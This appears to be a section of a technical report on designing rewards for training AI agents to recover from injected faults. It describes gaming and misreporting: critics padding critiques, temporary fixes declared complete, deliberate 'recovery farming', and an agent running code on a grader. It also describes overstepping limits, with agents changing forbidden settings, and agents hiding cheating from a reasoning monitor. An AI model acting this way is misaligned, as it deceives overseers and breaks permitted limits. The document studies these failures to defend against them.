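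Scores for noticing problems can also be gamed, as happened in work on critic models. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two responses and explain its choice, with extra reward when its critique resembled one written by a person. They first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the person's points that the critique covered. The model made a great many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse. They then switched to F1, which also penalises unnecessary points, but late in long training runs the model started repeating the same criticisms. The reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct choices fell, though the paper gives no figures. Wang and colleagues then told the judge to check for repetition first.

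A check that scores only whether the agent flagged an injected fault measures recall and ignores false alarms. An agent that questions every receipt gets full marks, and Kraishan's agents often raised false alarms even without such a reward. To avoid rewarding indiscriminate flagging, a trainer has to include fault-free rollouts and penalise false alarms, which takes extra computation.

The closest case to a tool-using agent under fault training is a 4-billion-parameter search agent described in Verma (2026), *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. Its reward was the sum of five terms. One measured the answer's overlap with the correct answer, and another rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text. The other three penalized tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Each term counted whether or not the answer was right.

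At training step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, although the training score had reached about 0.50 and 88% of answers looked well supported. The run collapsed into overlong outputs at step 1,302, and doubling the length limit did not prevent another collapse at step 1,416. Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but these figures show that it began earlier.

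These are one author's runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Verma also tried dropping the behavioural terms and rewarding only overlap with the correct answer, but the agent made far too many tool calls and training collapsed by about step 600.

### Repairs that don't last

A recovery check can also pass a repair that works only temporarily. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 20 tasks, each with a fault injected into a live business application. A repair passes only if the service runs normally under continuing traffic and the fix survives a restart or a recurrence of whatever triggered the fault.

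Of the 3,000 trials, 1,948 failed. In 782 of these failures (40%), the agent's change was in place when it declared the job finished but did not last, so a check at that moment would have passed the change. On the tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the reference fix in 595 trials and declared 549 of those complete, but only 15 passed.

These tests show how often an early check could have rewarded a temporary fix. They don't show agents learning to exploit a recovery score, because they weren't training runs. Some of the fixes may have been deliberate shortcuts. Fu and colleagues searched the trials for attempts to pass the checks without doing the intended repair, and they counted it as an exploit when an agent knowingly substituted a temporary recovery for a durable one. But they used a language model as the judge, and different judges agreed poorly in some cases.

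The researchers' own checks are the obvious remedy for gaming, though they have not always worked. After the agent finishes, a program measures the service under load for three more minutes and either restarts the affected part or triggers the fault again. Before using a task, the researchers confirmed that a correct solution passes and that doing nothing fails, and had other agents look for ways to cheat. In an earlier version of one task, an agent still managed to run its own code on the grading machine.

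In fault training, the trainer can't check early whether a repair will last. It could restart the booking system at step 7, but this would still miss a problem that only appears later, such as a reservation that lapses at step 30.

### Breaking things to be paid for repairing them

If every repair earns reward, an agent can earn more by creating more damage to repair, which is called recovery farming. Suppose the trainer gives a reward of 1 for a completed trip and 0.3 for each repaired payment. After step 7, the booking agent has 33 steps left. If it uses every two steps to cancel a good payment and pay again, it can collect 0.3 sixteen times, or 4.8 in all, without booking a hotel.

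*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic example, an agent that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal. There seems to be no documented case of a language-model agent that breaks things in order to repair them, so extending the example to fault training is an inference. The inflated mathematical solutions are a similar case, though, because the model created extra steps to get credit for them.

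A trainer who injects the faults knows what they are and can reward the agent at most once for fixing each one, so the agent earns nothing for repairing damage it caused itself. But the agent also gets no credit for correcting its unintentional mistakes, which was the purpose of the exercises that Zhang and colleagues built from failed tool calls.

The rule also gives the agent a reason to seek out faults. Random failures are frequent in *Bench2Robust*, so an agent rewarded for each recovery would gain from making unnecessary calls. Chen and colleagues avoid this because they don't reward individual recoveries.

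### Paying for the state and charging for the damage

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, offer a more general solution called potential-based shaping. The trainer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. For each step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is 0.3 when the payment is right and 0 when it isn't, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Repairing the payment earns 0.3, but breaking it costs 0.3, so a loop of breaking and repairing earns exactly nothing. With discounting, the loop makes a small loss, because the charge comes before the payment.

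The same holds for any path. Over a rollout of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the trainer also sets the potential to zero at the end of the rollout, only −Φ(s_0) remains. All rollouts from the same starting point then get the same total, so the extra reward can't change which behaviour is best. This is true even if the potential is badly wrong, for instance because the check behind it misses silent faults.

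The cancellation also removes most of the benefit for fault training. A group-relative trainer that sums each rollout's rewards would add the same amount to every rollout in the group, then remove it by subtracting the group average. A group in which every rollout fails would therefore still produce no update.

The method can help a trainer who credits each action only with the rewards that follow it. The undiscounted extra rewards from step t onwards add up to −Φ(s_t) regardless of what the agent does next, so they leave the average update unchanged and can make it less noisy. Setlur and colleagues' result about rewarding progress under the agent's own policy has the same form.

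A compromise is to keep the potential at the end of the rollout. The undiscounted total is then Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), which rewards the agent once for finishing with the right payment, however many times it broke and repaired the payment. Failed trips with the right payment score above failed trips without it. But the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent may stop after getting the payment right if the rest of the trip is hard, so the bonus has to be small. The trainer also has to run each rollout to the end.

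### Paying for steps only when the task succeeds

A simpler rule is to ignore the step score unless the agent completes the task. Wang and colleagues use it for their critic, which earns 0 for a wrong choice and 1 + λR for a right one, where R is the score for the critique and λ is its weight. They don't say whether they were using this rule when the model began repeating itself.

Verma uses a smooth version:

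reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (behavioural terms)

Here F1 measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one, and σ is the logistic function, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. The behavioural terms count for 0% of their value when F1 is 0, 31% when it is 0.5, and 73% when it is 1. Verma reports that the gaming stopped and that a version without the gate performed worse. The formula also switches off the penalties, so an agent whose answer is completely wrong loses no points for excessive tool calls.

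This drawback is greatest on hard faults, where all the rollouts in a group often fail. Step scores were supposed to help with such groups, but the gate sets them all to zero. Verma gives the same warning. The search agent got partial credit for nearly right answers, which kept the gate partly open, but a pass-or-fail result gives none.

Even in mixed groups, many good repairs earn no credit under the gate. In the running example, the agent finishes the trip 40% of the time after repairing either fault, so 60% of good repairs earn nothing. When every rollout in a group succeeds, the step score can now rank them, so the extra signal comes mainly from faults that the agent already handles well.

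### Centring the scores of failed runs

In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) keep the step scores of failed runs but stop them from raising the average reward for failure. Within each group, they subtract the failed runs' average step score from each failed run's score and leave the scores of successful runs unchanged. They then multiply these scores by a fixed weight and add them to the usual comparison by final result.

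In one of their examples, a fluent but wrong solution has a step score of 0.736. The failed solutions in its group average 0.643, so its bonus is only the difference, 0.093.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight solutions per problem in each of these versions:

| Reward | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 31.3% |
| With step scores, not centred | 67.8% | 30.8% |
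| With step scores, centred among failures | 74.9% | 35.1% |

Adding raw step scores gave slightly worse results than leaving them out, while adding centred ones clearly improved results. The benefit was less consistent at 7 billion parameters, a larger model size. On another benchmark, AMC 2023, the model trained with centred scores got 57.0%, compared with 66.0% for one trained on final answers alone.

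Rezaei Ravari and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced noise, arguing that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged. This would be true if they subtracted the same constant from every run, but they subtract it only from failures, which widens the gap between success and failure. If successful runs have an average step score of 0.80, for example, the gap in step scores grows from 0.157 to 0.80. Centring therefore pushes the agent harder towards success, which may be much of why it works. This explanation fits one of their comparisons, in which centring only the failures gave 74.1% on MATH-500 with four solutions per problem, against 63.8% for subtracting a single average from all runs.

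Unlike the gate, centring still produces an update when every run fails. If half of the failed trips include a repaired payment and the check scores repairs as 1, those trips get +0.5 and the others −0.5. The three rules compare as follows:

| Group | Final success only | Step scores paid only on success | Step scores centred among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | No update | No update | Favours failures with higher step scores |
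| Mixed | Favours successes | Also ranks the successes | Also ranks successes and failures |
| All succeed | No update | Favours successes with higher step scores | Gives more credit to higher step scores |

The weakness is in the first row, because centring sets the average score of failed runs but doesn't change their order. If a scorer gives higher scores to padded solutions or to agents that report a problem with every receipt, it will still rank them above other failures. When every run in a group fails, only that ranking guides the update.

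### Keeping the scorer up to date

A fixed scorer also becomes less accurate as the model it judges changes. Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the reward for critiques that had no human critique for comparison. This scorer's accuracy declined during training when they left it unchanged, but stayed high when they kept retraining it on the critic's latest output.

Updating the scorer instead of keeping it fixed had a small effect on the critic. It raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 55.5% with one base model and from 62.7% to 63.6% with another. Updating too aggressively lowered the first model's average to 54.1%. For examples without human critiques, basing the reward only on the scorer's predictions, and ignoring whether the choice was correct, made little difference to the first model but cut the second's accuracy on one benchmark from 52.0% to 35.6%.

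Retraining needs a steady supply of examples with trustworthy labels. Wang and colleagues had people write critiques. A fault trainer can get some labels more easily, because the environment logs which faults it injected and the final state of the payment records. But these logs don't show whether the agent noticed a fault it never acted on.

### Faults on which the judge can't decide

Suppose a trainer rewards a fault generator according to p(1−p), where p is the share of responses that a judge marks as having noticed the fault. The reward is highest when p is one half. The generator can achieve this by writing faults that the agent notices half the time, or faults for which the judge is equally likely to give either verdict regardless of the response.

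Suppose the fare was $239.60 and the receipt shows $240, which could be an error or ordinary rounding. The agent accepts the receipt and gives the same response in every rollout, but the judge flags half of these responses as a failure to notice. The measured p is 0.5 and the learnability is 0.25, the maximum possible, although the agent's behaviour has no variation for training to reinforce.

The variance of the verdicts splits into two parts. If v is the chance that the judge passes a particular response, then

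p(1−p) = variance of v between responses + average of v(1−v)

The first part comes from real differences between responses, and the second from the judge's inconsistency. For a fault that the agent repairs half the time, with a reliable judge, the first part is 0.25 and the second is 0. For the ambiguous receipt, the first is 0 and the second is 0.25. The total is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which source is responsible.

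This also harms selection, even when no model is exploiting the score. If 18 of the booking task's 360 candidate faults are ambiguous in this way, they will tend to rank near the top and could make up half of the 36 top-scoring faults a trainer picks. In the maze experiments, a critic's errors alone filled the training set with levels the agent had already mastered. A generator makes the problem worse because it learns from each round and can write more faults like those that scored well.

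Judging each response twice would reveal the problem without new rollouts. If the two verdicts are independent, their covariance across responses equals the first part of the variance. This covariance is zero on average for the ambiguous receipt. With nine responses, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, which is usually small enough to distinguish zero from 0.25, though a few ambiguous faults out of hundreds would still pass by chance.

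Majority voting is a less suitable remedy, though it does correct occasional slips. When Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 mathematical steps themselves, a vote over 16 judgements matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single judgement. But if the judge is evenly divided on a response, the majority verdict is still close to a coin flip. Reporting only that verdict hides the division, so a trainer should keep the vote counts.

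Repeated judging can't reveal that a judge is consistent for the wrong reason. Suppose the judge always passes "Payment complete, total $240" and always fails "Payment complete", because only the first mentions the amount. Its verdicts agree every time, so the difference between the two responses looks real. Detecting the error requires checking the verdicts against independent evidence, such as the final payment records from a few completed runs.

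A generator rewarded according to the agent's final success could instead exploit luck by writing faults that become permanent at random. Running several rollouts under each of Sakib's fixed schedules would expose these faults.

### Suspending faults whose scores rise alone

A trainer could also watch for gaming during training and quarantine any kind of fault whose judged score keeps rising while a held-out score stays flat or falls. None of the experiments in this section tested such a rule on fault environments, but Verma's search agent gives an idea of how it would perform.

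Exact answers fell by 6.9 points between training steps 500 and 1,000, so the trainer could have used the rule to stop the run 300 steps before the collapse. The trainer needs about 300 held-out questions at each check for a fall of that size to equal two standard errors. With nine kinds of fault and a 40-step task, 300 rollouts of each kind would take 108,000 agent steps per check. That is nearly as many steps as eight full rollouts of every candidate fault, which the short runs were meant to replace. The rule is therefore practical only for whole kinds of fault, and only occasionally.

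The choice of held-out score also matters. If the agent finishes the trip 40% of the time after a repair, a real improvement in the repair rate from 50% to 60% raises final success by only four points, from 20% to 24%. The trainer would need more than 800 rollouts both before and after to detect this gain at the same standard. With fewer, final success could look flat, and the rule would suspend a fault the agent was learning from. The final payment records would be a better held-out score because they show the full ten-point gain.

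### Pressure on the agent's reasoning

A judge that scores whether the agent noticed a fault has to read something the agent wrote, and the most revealing text is often the agent's private reasoning. If the judge's verdict feeds into the reward, training starts to shape that reasoning. The agent may learn to express suspicion about every receipt, or to leave out thoughts that the judge penalises, without changing what it does.

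Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found the second effect in coding agents (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). They penalised agents whose reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A developer who later reads the reasoning to find out why an agent paid twice would have less reliable evidence.

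The trainer can avoid most of this by hiding the agent's reasoning from any scorer that affects the reward. That scorer can instead score visible actions, such as whether the agent rereads the reservation before relying on a report. Letting a scorer read the reasoning is much less risky when its score only selects faults, because the agent gains nothing by changing what it writes.

### Learning to get round a legitimate refusal

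Recovery training treats blocks as obstacles to get around, but some blocks enforce rules. An authorization error could mean that an access token has expired and the agent should renew it, or that the agent isn't allowed to issue refunds and should stop or ask. If every way around a block earns credit, the agent may learn to treat both cases the same way.

Agents already overstep such limits. In 448 of the failures in *Incident-Arena*, the agent changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change, and 51 of these involved protected database settings. Fu and colleagues did not train these agents, so the figures don't show whether recovery rewards would make this behavior worse.

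To teach the difference, a trainer would have to include refusals that the agent must respect and give no credit for getting around them. *Bench2Robust* has impossible tasks but no separate reward for stopping. The error message also has to show which kind of block the agent has met. If an expired token and a forbidden refund both return "access denied", the agent can only guess, and the score would again depend on luck.
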